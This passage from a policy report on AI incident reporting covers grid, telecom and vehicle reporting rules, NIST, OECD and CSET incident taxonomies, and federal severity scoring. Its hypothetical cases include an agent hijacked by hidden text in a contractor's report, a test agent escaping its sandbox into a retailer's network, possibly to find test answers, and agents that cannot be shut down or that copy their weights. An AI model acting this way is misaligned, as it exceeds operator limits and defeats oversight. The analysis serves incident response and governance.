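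Cause-neutral reporting avoids the problem of lawful authority because an effect, such as an outage or a crash, triggers the duty to report. The company can explain the cause later. This suits AI failures, since a company may have to report within an hour but may not understand the failure for weeks. Under the federal reporting rule for critical infrastructure, by contrast, a cyber incident triggers the duty.

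Three federal systems already work largely this way. The Department of Energy's *Form DOE-417 Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report* covers the grid. *Disruptions to Communications*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), contains the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) rules on communications outages. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers crashes that involve automated driving.

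| System | Examples of triggers | First report due | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE-417 | A utility deliberately cuts off 100 MW or more in an emergency | Within 1 hour | Final report within 72 hours |
| DOE-417 | More than 50,000 customers lose power for at least an hour | Within 6 hours | Final report within 72 hours |
| FCC, for a cable company | A telephone outage lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes | Within 120 minutes of discovery | Initial report within 72 hours, final within 30 days |
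| NHTSA, serious crash | Someone dies or goes to the hospital after a crash with the automation engaged | Within 5 days of notice | Updates as needed |
| NHTSA, lesser crash | A vehicle with an automated driving system causes or suffers more than $1,000 in property damage | By the 15th of the next month | Updates as needed |

Most of the 27 triggers on the Energy Department's form for grid incidents are effects, though some are causes, such as a physical attack. In the forecasting example, each of the three utilities cut off 100 MW and would have to report within an hour. If the error had been slightly smaller and each had cut off 95 MW, none would have met that trigger or the 50,000-customer trigger, although together they would have disconnected 285 MW and 114,000 customers. The shared failure could then go unreported unless something else on the list happened, such as a public appeal to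 save electricity.

The form also has no box for a software or AI malfunction among its causes, which include weather, equipment failure, cyber events and operator action. The Department of Energy's *DOE-417 Form Instructions* define a cyber event as a disruption caused by unauthorized access, so a malfunction does not qualify. If a dispatcher disconnected a healthy line on the tool's advice, "operator action" would be accurate but would omit the tool's part. The report would mention the tool only if the utility chose to describe it in the narrative.

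Other parts of the form are well suited to reporting cascades. Under the department's regulations in the eCFR, the utility must state in its initial report whether the outage interrupted known critical services, such as hospitals, pumping stations or air traffic control. But CISA automatically receives a copy only if the utility ticks a box to allow it. Otherwise CISA would have to ask the department for the information, and it might not know there was anything to request.

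**Communications.** The FCC measures an outage by multiplying the number of users affected by its length, so 30,000 telephone users without service for 30 minutes would reach 900,000 user-minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters* traces the reporting system to the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the duty to report also covers "sunny day" outages, which are unrelated to attacks or disasters. A telephone company whose AI tool shut down part of its network would have to report the outage, just as it would if a construction crew had cut a cable.

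The FCC's rules would usually miss an outage at the AI provider itself because they apply to companies that provide communications and exclude equipment makers and vendors that do not run networks or services for those companies. Coverage of internet access is also weak. The FCC's *Extension of the Commission's Rules Regarding Outage Reporting* (2012) added internet telephone services but put off a decision on broadband outages, and the current list of covered providers still has no separate entry for broadband. The reports are presumptively confidential, so outsiders would also struggle to learn from them. Agencies with direct access can publish only anonymous figures that combine at least four providers.

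**Automated driving.** NHTSA's order is the closest of the three to a reporting rule for AI. Reporting depends on whether the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, not on whether the automation was to blame. A failed attempt to switch it on also counts as engagement. The company therefore cannot avoid reporting by concluding that the human driver was at fault.

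NHTSA's order covers automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task at least some of the time, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver must stay attentive. It binds only the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names, and it lasts for three years. Only crashes have to be reported, so a fleet of driverless taxis that froze and blocked an ambulance would not trigger a report if there were no crash, although NHTSA could still investigate. In a notice on continuing the program, NHTSA described crashes involving these systems as "a primary source of information" about possible defects.

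NHTSA narrowed its crash reporting order in 2025. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports objected that companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because the vehicle needed towing. Even specialists have had trouble with the definitions. NHTSA found that companies had reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa.

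The Energy Department could apply the idea behind the "engaged" test by asking on its form whether an AI system had recommended or carried out any relevant action shortly before the disturbance. A yes would not show that AI was responsible, and utilities would almost always answer yes if they came to use AI for nearly everything. A follow-up question about what the system did would make the answer more informative. The form's current approval expires on May 31, 2027, so the department will soon have a chance to change it.

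A better reporting form would still leave out most near-misses. If a dispatcher rejects an AI tool's bad advice, no customer loses power and there is no effect to report. To learn about these cases, the government would need either a separate reporting requirement or voluntary reports from utilities willing to disclose them.

### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

In August 2026, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding AI to the 16 existing critical infrastructure sectors, with CISA as the lead agency for cyber threats (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The new sector would include frontier models and their weights, data centers, AI chips and the platforms that deliver models to customers.

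The group argues that many services depend on a few models, so one attack "could cascade across multiple sectors at once". Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, told Johnson that CISA was the best choice because it already manages eight sectors and works on problems that cross industries.

Designation would give AI companies access to federal services, often for free, including incident response, help keeping operations running, security software and threat intelligence. It would also clarify who coordinates, since CISA would presumably take on the sector agency's role for AI companies under Directive 41. In the forecasting example, CISA would have an established contact at the model's provider and could ask which other customers had received the same faulty forecasts. That could help while there was still time to start the spare plants.

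The grid operator would benefit less directly, since it already belongs to the energy sector. Designation also would not change the definition of an incident, and a bad forecast would still involve nobody acting without lawful authority. The case for the proposal rests mainly on attacks. CISA could respond as it did to the CrowdStrike outage, but it does not need a new sector to do that.

Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, objected in Johnson's article that other industries, including space and cloud computing, have made similar requests, and that trying to name one lead agency for AI security would start a bureaucratic turf war. Johnson notes that the Commerce and Treasury departments have become more prominent under the Trump administration. Hayden still expects the government to cover frontier models eventually, but thinks it might do so through an existing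 sector such as information technology.

The proposed boundary could also cause problems because it covers organizations whose "primary purpose" is to develop, train, deploy and operate AI systems. A utility that built its own forecasting model would certainly fall outside this description, and a general cloud company might too, even if its failure would take several AI models offline. CISA might also lack the capacity to take on a large and fast-changing industry while it rebuilds its staff.

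The case for designation is therefore stronger for attacks on AI companies than for AI failures at infrastructure operators. Regulators are already taking a narrower approach to some of the physical risks. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) would require large computing sites that meet certain physical and electrical criteria to register and follow reliability standards. The standards would apply to a data center big enough to destabilize the grid whether it was training an AI model or mining cryptocurrency. They would reduce the danger from a sudden disconnection, but not from a model that gives a utility the wrong forecast.

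## Comparing the schemes and classifying mixed cases

A single event can include an attack on an AI system, a break-in carried out with AI and a blackout. Several organizations have devised schemes for classifying such events, but these often disagree because each depends on a different feature. CISA's playbook classifies an event by its target. An event counts as an AI-enabled attack because of the attacker's tool, and as a control incident because of the source of the action. Other schemes depend on whether anyone intended harm, or on whether any harm occurred.

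### NIST's two categories

At NIST's workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed dividing AI incidents into two categories. "AI under attack" covers AI cybersecurity incidents, which they defined as the playbook does. "Misuse or malfunction" covers AI-induced incidents, in which "the development, use, or malfunction of an AI system caused harm" other than through a compromise of the system's security. They described AI as the object in an attack and as the subject in misuse or malfunction. They also suggested that NIST could consider only some harms, such as those to national security and public safety.

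The examples of AI-induced incidents cover both misuse and malfunctions. The misuse examples include using a model to help create a biological weapon, and a state running hacking operations through several accounts with an AI provider. The malfunctions include invented facts, chatbots that encourage a user's delusions, and "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score without properly doing what its designers wanted.

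Calling AI the subject makes sense for a grid tool that misreads the weather, but less sense for the biological weapon, where a person uses AI to do the harm. The Department of Homeland Security's 2024 guidelines gave attacks using AI their own category, but NIST's proposal groups them with accidents. That is awkward for responders because only misuse involves a culprit for the FBI to find. Any response plan for the combined category would almost immediately have to split into separate procedures for misuse and malfunctions.

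The proposal helps with one hard case, copying a model by querying it through its public interface. Raunak and Cihon list this as misuse when the copier wants to train an uncensored version, but they list model theft as an attack.

NIST planned a separate workstream for each category. In one, it would update existing cybersecurity practices to cover attacks on AI. In the other, it would write recommendations for responding to misuse and malfunction, particularly where they harm national security or public safety. This focus keeps the work manageable but doesn't fit all of the examples. A chatbot that encourages one user to self-harm may contribute to a death, but this is hardly a national security matter, and people could disagree about whether it is a public safety matter.

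Speakers at the workshop differed over how much new guidance responders need. NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) summarizes their talks. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued that responding to AI incidents is "not a new discipline", only the usual planning cycle applied to new assets such as models and training pipelines. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity agreed that the cycle still applies, but thought AI agents create a specific weakness in each phase. James Perry, CrowdStrike's head of incident response, was more pessimistic, describing AI infrastructure as short-lived and "often unlogged", conditions that existing investigative methods were not designed for.

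NIST published IR 8621, its report on the workshop, on November 2. NIST announced it as a report on attacks on AI systems and harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". Neither category's name had included unintended actions in May. Control incidents, which NIST had helped to define in October, seem to fit under that phrase.

NIST's summary of the findings is mostly a list of work still to do. NIST intends to update the main incident-response guide, clarify responsibilities, and explore new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. It also lists monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing. The report reflects participants' views, and NIST calls the findings a foundation for its future work, so they do not yet settle how to classify an incident. Better evidence collection would probably help most with classification, because choosing between NIST's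 two categories requires knowing whether someone attacked the AI.

### Schemes based on harm and intent

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, defines an AI incident by its consequences. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the definition in their survey of the field. An incident occurs when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

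- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

NIST's working definition of an AI-induced incident describes development, use and malfunction in nearly the same words as the OECD definition, so the two should usually give the same result for accidents. If an intruder manipulates the grid operator's tool and causes a blackout, however, the blackout is still an AI incident under the OECD definition, but NIST's proposal puts it in the category for attacks. The OECD definition also covers many harms that cyber responders such as CISA do not handle, for example when a hiring tool illegally rejects older applicants.

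The OECD definition excludes near-misses. The OECD has a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit public archive, includes near-misses. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Because the harm need only be alleged, the editors can add a case before anyone has proved what happened. That is sensible for an archive, which can correct an entry later with little effort, but it would work badly as a legal trigger because a company could not easily tell whether a stranger's accusation obliged it to file a report.

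The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, sorts cases by how the harm came about. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, identifies six mechanisms. The first three below involve an intention to cause harm and the others do not:

- **Harm by design:** a developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as an app that makes fake nude images of real people.
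- **AI misuse:** a user does harm with a system that its developer meant for something else.
- **Attacks on AI systems:** a cyberattack causes an AI system to behave harmfully, or to fail to act.
- **AI failures:** a system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased results.
- **Failures of human oversight:** the people supervising a system do not catch or correct its mistakes.
- **Integration harm:** a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where someone has deployed it.

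The mechanisms for human oversight and integration cover cases that other schemes tend to fail to distinguish. In Hoffmann's example of failed oversight, a testing company used voice recognition to catch people who sat English tests for others. The software flagged 97 percent of the recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government canceled visas and began deportations. An investigator who recorded only a software failure might fix the software and leave the reviewers as uncritical as before. An investigator could make the same mistake at the grid operator if a dispatcher had carried out an obviously wrong instruction.

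One of Hoffmann's examples of integration harm is a gunfire detection system in Chicago. It sent police out about 70 times a day, and officers took longer to reach people who had called 911. Nothing had malfunctioned, so a responder looking for a fault would not have found one.

Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database and then tested them on a random sample of 200. A case could involve more than one mechanism. AI failures played a part in 89 of the sampled cases, more than any other mechanism. In 48 cases she could not tell misuse from harm by design, because outsiders rarely know which model someone used or what its developer intended.

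The sample was random, but it came from a database that depends on journalists, who prefer striking stories, so the figures do not show that failures cause 44.5 percent of all AI harm. Most of the attacks on AI in the database took place in experiments and hurt nobody. The evidence for the mechanisms is therefore stronger for biased software and car crashes than for the intrusions that CISA and the FBI handle.

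### Five cases

The differences are easier to see when the schemes have to deal with the same events. Consider five hypothetical cases:

- **Hijacked agent:** hidden text in a contractor's report tells a utility's AI agent to open a breaker. The agent obeys, and 2,000 customers lose power for an hour.
- **Stolen weights:** a thief copies a model's weights from its developer. Three months later, a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital, which has to postpone operations.
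- **Stray test agent:** a developer tells an agent to stay inside a simulated network. The agent leaves it, enters a retailer's real network, reads some technical files and changes nothing.
- **Faulty update:** a vendor's update disables an AI tool that several cities use to dispatch ambulances. The repair takes two hours, and some patients wait longer for help.
- **Blocked request:** someone asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen for use as a weapon. The chatbot refuses, and the provider closes the account.

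None of the organizations has ruled on these cases, so the answers below are interpretations of their definitions. The stolen weights case has two rows because the answers differ for the theft and the break-in.

| Case | NIST's two categories | OECD | AI Incident Database | CSET mechanism | Control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | AI under attack | Yes | Yes | Attack on an AI system | No |
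| Stolen weights: the theft | AI under attack | Probably not | Arguable | No clear fit | No |
| Stolen weights: the break-in | Misuse | Yes | Yes | Misuse | No |
| Stray test agent | Malfunction, if there was harm | Probably not | Probably, as near harm | AI failure, if there was harm | Yes |
| Faulty update | Malfunction | Yes | Yes | AI failure | No |
| Blocked request | No | No | Arguable | None without harm | No |

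**The hijacked agent** is the easiest mixed case to classify. Only the control-incident definition excludes it, because NIST, NSA and CISA treat an action that follows an injected prompt as instructed. But an agent that follows instructions in any document it reads also has a design problem, which the record could list as a contributing factor.

**The stolen weights** make it unclear where an incident begins and ends, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question. The theft and the break-in have different victims and happen three months apart, and the thief and the hacker may be different people. Two linked records would probably work better than one. Schemes that require harm from an AI system's use or behavior would not apply until the hospital was in trouble, because copying a file does not make the model do anything. The best time to warn possible victims would have been three months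 earlier, when the weights were stolen. The AI Incident Database could perhaps count the theft as harm to the developer's property.

For the hospital, the break-in is also an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a label that none of the schemes in the table gives it.

**The stray test agent** is the case on which the schemes differ most. It caused a control incident as soon as it left the simulated network for the retailer's, because the definition of a control incident does not require harm. The OECD definition does require harm, and reading technical files may not count. Reading customers' medical details could count, since a privacy violation might breach laws that protect fundamental rights.

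NIST's two categories fit this case poorly because nobody attacked the AI and it is unclear whether there was any harm. Malfunction is the closest label. If the agent broke in to find the answers to its test, its behavior resembles the reward hacking on Raunak and Cihon's list.

**The faulty update** is an incident under four of the five schemes. It is not a control incident, because the vendor released the update and the cities had agreed to receive it, so no agent overstepped its limits. It would have been one if an AI agent had released the update without the approval it needed. Both federal statutes would probably exclude the case because there was no intruder, as with the CrowdStrike outage.

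**The blocked request** does not clearly count as an incident under any of the schemes, even though NIST lists help with a biological weapon as an example of misuse. NIST's definition requires harm, and the refusal prevented it. The request was not a control near-miss either, because the chatbot behaved as its operator wanted. The case might qualify for the AI Incident Database if the danger was close enough, for example if the user had already extracted half of the method by rewording the request. An event can matter to the government without being an incident, and the FBI might care more about this user than about a test agent that read a retailer's files.

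### Questions for a duty officer

A duty officer, the person who takes the first call, has no time to compare five schemes. The cases suggest starting with what people can see and leaving intent until later:

1. What harm or disruption is visible, and is it spreading?
2. Has anyone or anything entered a system, or taken or changed information, without permission? If so, the owner has a cybersecurity incident, whether the intruder was a person or an agent.
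3. What part did AI play? It may have been the target, the attacker's tool or the source of the action, or it may have had nothing to do with the problem.
4. Who or what told the AI to act? An outsider's hidden instruction points to an attack on the AI, and a harmful order from its own user points to misuse. If nobody gave the instruction, the event is a control incident when the agent significantly breached its operator's limits, and otherwise a failure.
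5. If there was no harm, what prevented it? The answer helps to separate a near-miss from an ordinary refusal.

These questions sort the five cases reasonably well when the officer has complete information. The officer would trace the hijacked agent to the planted text, the stray agent to the broken limit, and the ambulance delays to the vendor's mistake. The officer would classify the hospital break-in as a cybersecurity incident from the second question onward and add misuse of AI later.

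The officer will not have complete information in the first hours. Suppose the officer gets a call 15 minutes after the hijacked agent opens the breaker. The harm is obvious, since 2,000 customers have no power. But the log looks like normal operation, so it does not show whether anyone entered a system without permission. The agent clearly opened the breaker, but it may also have been a target. Finding out who told it to do so would require going through everything it had read, which might take days.

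That is possible only if the utility kept a record. Lambros argued that an investigation into an AI agent fails unless a "reproducibility envelope" was captured before the incident. This presumably means enough detail to run the same steps again, such as the model version, its settings and its inputs.

The initial call may also be unreliable. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A caller might know only that the power went out or that a chatbot gave a strange answer. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University found that existing records of AI incidents often rely on second-hand accounts and omit information about the systems involved.

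The missing answers matter for containment as well as paperwork, because the right method may depend on the cause. Saul pointed out that responders may have to choose between stopping an agent halfway through its work, restoring an earlier version of a model and cutting off the documents it consults. Restoring an earlier version may not help if the cause is planted text, because that version may follow the same text. Cutting off the documents will not fix a faulty update, and it may disable other systems that need them.

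Some measures are useful before anyone knows the cause. Lambros argued that responders have to contain an agent by restricting what it is authorized to do, instead of by isolating sections of the network. At the utility, this could mean removing the agent's permission to operate breakers and having dispatchers operate them by hand. The agent could then do no more switching, whether it was hijacked, disobedient or mistaken, provided it could not restore its own access. The officer should therefore consider this step after the first question and continue with the remaining questions once the immediate danger has passed.

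In some cases, the duty officer's organization will never have the answers. The hospital, for example, has no way to know that someone stole a model from a developer three months earlier. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single organization can see all the signs of harm. An officer at a federal agency could do better by matching reports from several organizations, but only if those reports recorded comparable facts.

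### One broad definition or several narrow ones

Under a single broad definition, the caller would not need to know the cause. Any event in which AI seemed to be involved in harm or a near miss would count as an AI incident, and officials would sort out the details afterward. This would clearly help with the stray test agent and the faulty update, which fall between narrower definitions. Broad collection might also reveal patterns. Sidhu and colleagues note the argument that some harms look trivial one at a time but are severe in total. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, similarly said in the summary of his workshop talk that isolated incidents reveal little about how likely they are to happen again.

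Companies and agencies also have good reasons to prefer narrow definitions. A company needs to know in advance which incidents it must report, and an agency needs to know which cases are its job. If an incident is anything in which AI did or nearly did harm, neither has a clear answer. A broad definition can also produce too many trivial reports. If one provider blocked 1,000 suspicious requests a day and had to report each of them, it would send the government 365,000 reports a year, and the officials reading them could easily miss the serious ones.

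A legal duty to report incidents under the AI Incident Database's very broad definition would probably produce many more reports than the database has collected. By October 2025, it had collected only about 1,200 incidents in almost five years, according to Hoffmann. The count is low largely because the database relies on press coverage, and journalists do not write about every refusal or wrong answer. Under a legal duty, companies would have to report incidents whether or not the press covered them, and those afraid of penalties would probably report anything that might count.

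Narrow definitions have drawbacks that are harder to notice. An event that fits none of them may go unreported, so nobody learns that the definitions have a gap. Narrow definitions can also require information that is not yet known early in an incident. The utility cannot choose between a form for attacks and a form for malfunctions while it is still looking for hidden text.

Separating legal duties from record-keeping resolves part of the disagreement. Sidhu and colleagues argue that inconsistent definitions cause friction because a definition determines what people are obliged to do. They are much less worried about multiple taxonomies, since these can answer different questions about the same case. For instance, one record can include both the cause of the ambulance delays and the harm to patients without conflict.

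The best arrangement is therefore probably to use a broad definition for accepting and recording reports, and narrow ones for legal duties. A utility could report any suspected AI incident to one place, but would have to do so only when a specific trigger applied, such as a blackout above a certain size. Officials could then add NIST's categories, a CSET mechanism and the control-incident label to the same record.

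Under this arrangement, an intake office would still have to redirect complaints about hiring tools and other matters that cyber responders cannot handle, and CISA is short of staff. Some companies would also hesitate to report an event voluntarily if the government called it an "incident" from the start, because customers or courts might take the word as an admission. Calling it a "suspected incident" would make them slightly less reluctant.

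### Labels that can change

If a report can arrive before anyone knows the cause, its labels must be able to change. Sidhu and colleagues describe an existing taxonomy of AI failures that marks each label as "known" or "potential" to show readers how much confidence to place in it. They also mention a proposal to mark dates as known, estimated or unknown.

The hijacked agent shows how this might work. On Monday afternoon, the utility reports that it lost power after an AI agent opened a breaker and that the cause is unknown. On Tuesday, engineers find no sign of a break-in and mark malfunction as potential. On Thursday, someone discovers the hidden text in the contractor's report. The label changes to a known attack on an AI system, and the earlier entries remain in the record with their dates. The utility never has to file a false report, and the FBI can see when evidence of an attacker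 first appeared.

Reporting forms differ in how much detail they ask for at first about an incident's cause. The European Commission's template initially asks what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause for a final report, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The OECD's framework asks for more detailed causes from the start, such as human error, intentional misuse or overreliance on the system. The Commission's approach is better suited to the first hours after an incident, although an open question can produce a useless answer. A few fixed choices, including "unknown", with space for an explanation would probably work best.

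Responders need a working assumption until investigators know the cause. In borderline cases, Hoffmann assumed that harm was unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary. That is fair when a researcher is counting old cases and does not want to accuse anyone without proof, but it would be dangerous during an emergency, because an attacker might still be active and deleting evidence. Responders should save the evidence as if there had been an attack, even while the recorded cause is "unknown".

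Companies could also abuse changeable labels. A company might leave the cause as unknown forever to avoid admitting that its own agent had broken the rules, or change the label to try to restart a deadline. Deadlines should run from the harm or the discovery of the intrusion, whatever the event's label. An unknown cause should also have a review date, when the company must either name a likely cause or explain what it still cannot find out.

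Statistics would become harder to compare, because a count made in March could change by June without any new incidents. Agencies could deal with this by publishing the date of each count and the share of cases still unresolved. That share may stay high, since Hoffmann had to leave almost a quarter of her sample partly unresolved even without the pressure of an emergency.

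## Severity scores and the threshold for a federal response

An incident's category describes the kind of event, but whether the federal government mobilizes depends on its severity. A hijacked AI agent that opens one breaker for an hour belongs in the same category as one that blacks out three states. The first might lead to a phone call from CISA, while the White House would focus on the second.

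### The severity levels

The federal Cyber Incident Severity Schema has six levels, numbered 0 to 5, based on an incident's likely effect on the country. The descriptions below condense notification guidelines issued under the name of US-CERT, a response team that CISA has since absorbed.

| Level | Name and color | Expected consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency (black) | Imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives |
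| 4 | Severe (red) | Significant impact likely on public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations or civil liberties |
| 3 | High (orange) | Demonstrable impact likely on any of these, or on public confidence |
| 2 | Medium (yellow) | Impact possible |
| 1 | Low (green) | Impact unlikely |
| 0 | Baseline (blue or white) | Impact highly unlikely, or an unsubstantiated or inconsequential event |

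The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3, because an incident at Level 3 or above normally counts as "significant" under Directive 41. The directive's test of "demonstrable harm" covers much the same national interests as the severity scale. Agencies can respond to a significant incident by forming a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary body that runs the joint response. Below Level 3, they may still help the victim, but as routine business. The directive also covers related incidents that are significant only when taken together, which could matter if one faulty AI model causes many small failures.

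A related term, "major incident," applies to incidents at federal agencies. FISMA requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to define the term, and an agency must tell Congress about a major incident within seven days of identifying it. OMB restates the definition in its periodic guidance. The fiscal year 2025 guidance used almost the same words as Directive 41 to cover incidents likely to cause demonstrable harm. It also covered breaches of personal information likely to cause such harm. Unauthorized access to the personal information of 100,000 or more people automatically counted as a major incident.

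The affected agency decides whether an incident is major, though US-CERT says it will suggest that label for anything it rates High. Under the guidelines, every major incident is also a significant one. An agency would have little discretion if its chatbot exposed 100,000 tax records to an intruder, but if its AI agent switched off its own monitoring, it would have to judge whether demonstrable harm was likely, and might reasonably conclude that it was not. The term applies only to agencies, so an incident on a private utility's own systems cannot be major, no matter how large a blackout it causes.

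### How CISA calculates a score

CISA uses the National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS) to rate incidents on a scale from 0 to 100. The system has eight factors:

| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Functional impact | Damage to the victim's services, from none to the denial of a critical service |
| Information impact | What data the victim lost, from none to the destruction of a critical system |
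| Recoverability | Whether the victim can predict its recovery time, and whether it needs outside help |
| Location of observed activity | How deep in the network the activity was, from the outer edge to safety systems such as fire suppression |
| Observed activity | What the attacker has done, on a scale that runs from preparation to effect |
| Actor characterization | What type of actor was involved |
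| Cross-sector dependency | How much other sectors rely on the victim |
| Potential impact | The national effect if the victim's service failed completely |

A federal agency reporting an incident supplies the functional impact, information impact, recoverability and location. CISA's incident handlers assess the actor, the dependency and the potential impact. Agencies do not currently have to describe the observed activity.

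Each possible answer has a score and each factor has a weight. As the Cyber Policy Portal explains, CISA multiplies each answer's score by the factor's weight and adds the results:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈

CISA then rescales the total so that the mildest possible set of answers gets 0 and the worst gets 100:

Score = 100 × (S − lowest possible S) ÷ (highest possible S − lowest possible S)

The score determines the priority level, which uses the same colors as the severity schema but splits Baseline into minor (blue) and negligible (white). An agency should receive its rating within an hour of reporting, so the first score is often based on incomplete information.

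An outsider can follow this method but cannot reproduce a real score, because US-CERT's online calculator, the *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, uses "notional" settings that differ from the agency's own. The demo advises other organizations to choose values that suit their needs.

### Scoring two identical blackouts

Suppose a grid operator's AI tool, which can open breakers, disconnects several healthy lines. Sixty thousand customers lose power for three hours, and the operator needs a neighboring utility's help to restore service. In one version, hackers working for a foreign state had taken control of the tool, and in the other, the tool misread the weather. All the weights, scores and cutoffs in this example are illustrative, not CISA's.

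| Factor | Weight | State intruder | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | 20% | 100 | 100 |
| Observed activity | 15% | 100 | 0 |
| Location of observed activity | 15% | 70 | 70 |
| Actor characterization | 10% | 100 | 0 |
| Information impact | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Recoverability | 10% | 40 | 40 |
| Cross-sector dependency | 10% | 80 | 80 |
| Potential impact | 10% | 60 | 60 |
| **Weighted score** | **100%** | **73.5** | **48.5** |

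Each factor runs from 0 to 100 and the weights add up to 100 percent, so the rescaling does not change the scores. The malfunction scores 25 points lower than the intrusion, a drop of about a third, although the same customers lost power for the same length of time. If Medium started at 40 and High at 60, the intrusion would be rated High and the malfunction Medium.

The type of actor accounts for only 10 of the 25 points, and without them the intrusion would score 63.5, which is still High. The other 15 come from observed activity, because a malfunction has no attacker whose progress an analyst could rate. The gap could be wider. An analyst might leave the malfunction's location at zero because there was no hostile activity to locate, which would lower its score to 38. Real intruders also often steal administrators' passwords, and if that raised the information impact to 80, the intrusion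 would score 81.5.

CISA's real weights would give different totals, but dropping two factors from their highest score to zero would still lower the result by their combined share of the weight. If CISA gave actor and activity 40 percent between them, a malfunction would score up to 40 points lower, however much damage it did.

Hackers who have blacked out one city may still be inside the network, and inside other utilities too, which is a good reason to score the intrusion higher. But a faulty model can also be running at other utilities, and it may repeat its mistake in similar weather. The severity level descriptions do not mention an attacker, so an official who relied on them alone would probably put both blackouts at the same level. The score and the schema can therefore disagree about a malfunction, even though CISA designed them to match.

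A real attack can also score low in its first hours. The demonstration calculator counts an unanswered question as zero and displays a notice that the score will be inaccurate until every question is answered. An analyst who didn't know the cause might therefore score the state intrusion at 48.5 at first, and the score would rise to 73.5 only after someone found the intruder. Reporting a range of 48.5 to 73.5 would be more honest and would let officials know that the incident might turn out to be High.

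The reporting form has a similar bias. US-CERT's list of nine attack vectors has no entry for a malfunction, and even "other" refers to an attack method that does not fit elsewhere. A victim can choose "unknown" at first and update it later.

### What the scores leave out

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA left severity scores for control incidents to future work, and NIST's November summary of its plans does not mention them. The existing system lacks at least five facts that responders to an AI incident may need:

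- **How much the agent could do without approval.** An agent that must ask before each step usually does less damage in an hour than one that can act freely.
- **Whether anyone can stop it.** One of the NCISS options for functional impact is "loss of control", but the description refers to a critical system that has become unavailable. An agent that its operator cannot switch off is a different problem. The framework from Japan AISI makes controllability, meaning containment, one of its evaluation criteria, along with observability.
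- **Whether copies exist.** Shutting down one copy of a model achieves little if another is running elsewhere. The October guidance asks operators to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored.
- **How many organizations use the same model.** The potential impact factor covers the loss of one victim's service, so a fault in a model that 40 utilities use could look like a local problem at each of them.
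- **How bad a near-miss could have been.** A narrowly avoided disaster causes no functional impact and therefore scores little.

The number of users is probably the easiest gap to fill. The security company LIFARS (2018) noted that the scoring system did not account for several compromises at once, though analysts could correct for this by hand. The federal response plan discusses how to combine connected incidents in a campaign, but a campaign implies an attacker. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre includes the number of victims in its five-point scale. IT Brew (2025) reports that the centre counts the organizations that lost at least £1,000 in a cyber event and adds up their losses. An MIT thesis, *Quantifying the Severity of a Cybersecurity Incident for Incident Reporting* (2024), proposes a score for each reporting organization that analysts could aggregate. Either approach would make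 a shared fault more visible, but only after many organizations had reported it.

Adding the missing facts to the weighted average would not solve the problem, because an average lets low scores on some factors offset a high score on another. Suppose the grid agent tries to open every breaker on the network and fails only because a password has expired. With the illustrative weights, the attempt would score 10.5 points for location, 8 for dependency and 6 for potential impact, or 24.5 in total. Suppose also that nobody can shut the agent down, and that CISA has a ninth factor for this, weighted the same as recoverability. The score would rise only to about 31, well short of Medium, even though the agent might try again with a working password.

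### Triggers that override the score

In an international proposal, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, put a few automatic triggers ahead of any scoring. Their framework is a flowchart for deciding whether an incident needs coordination between countries. It ends in escalation, an alert or no action, after these steps:

1. **Cause.** Was AI part of the causal chain? If the evidence is weak, the incident stays in the process while investigators check.
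2. **Scope.** Is the system in an excluded field, such as defense? The framework proposes no exclusions.
3. **Immediate triggers.** Did an AI system give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a model that would greatly help people do harm, without confirmed containment? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down a system? One yes is enough to escalate.
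4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assessors add up the harm.
5. **Severity.** Has the harm in any one category reached Level 4 ("severe") or Level 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread.** Has confirmed harm occurred in more than one country, or is it still spreading in a way that other countries must help to contain?
7. **Irreversible harm.** Does permanent damage in one country have consequences in others?
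8. **Near-miss.** Did the event reveal a danger that may affect other systems? This leads to an alert.

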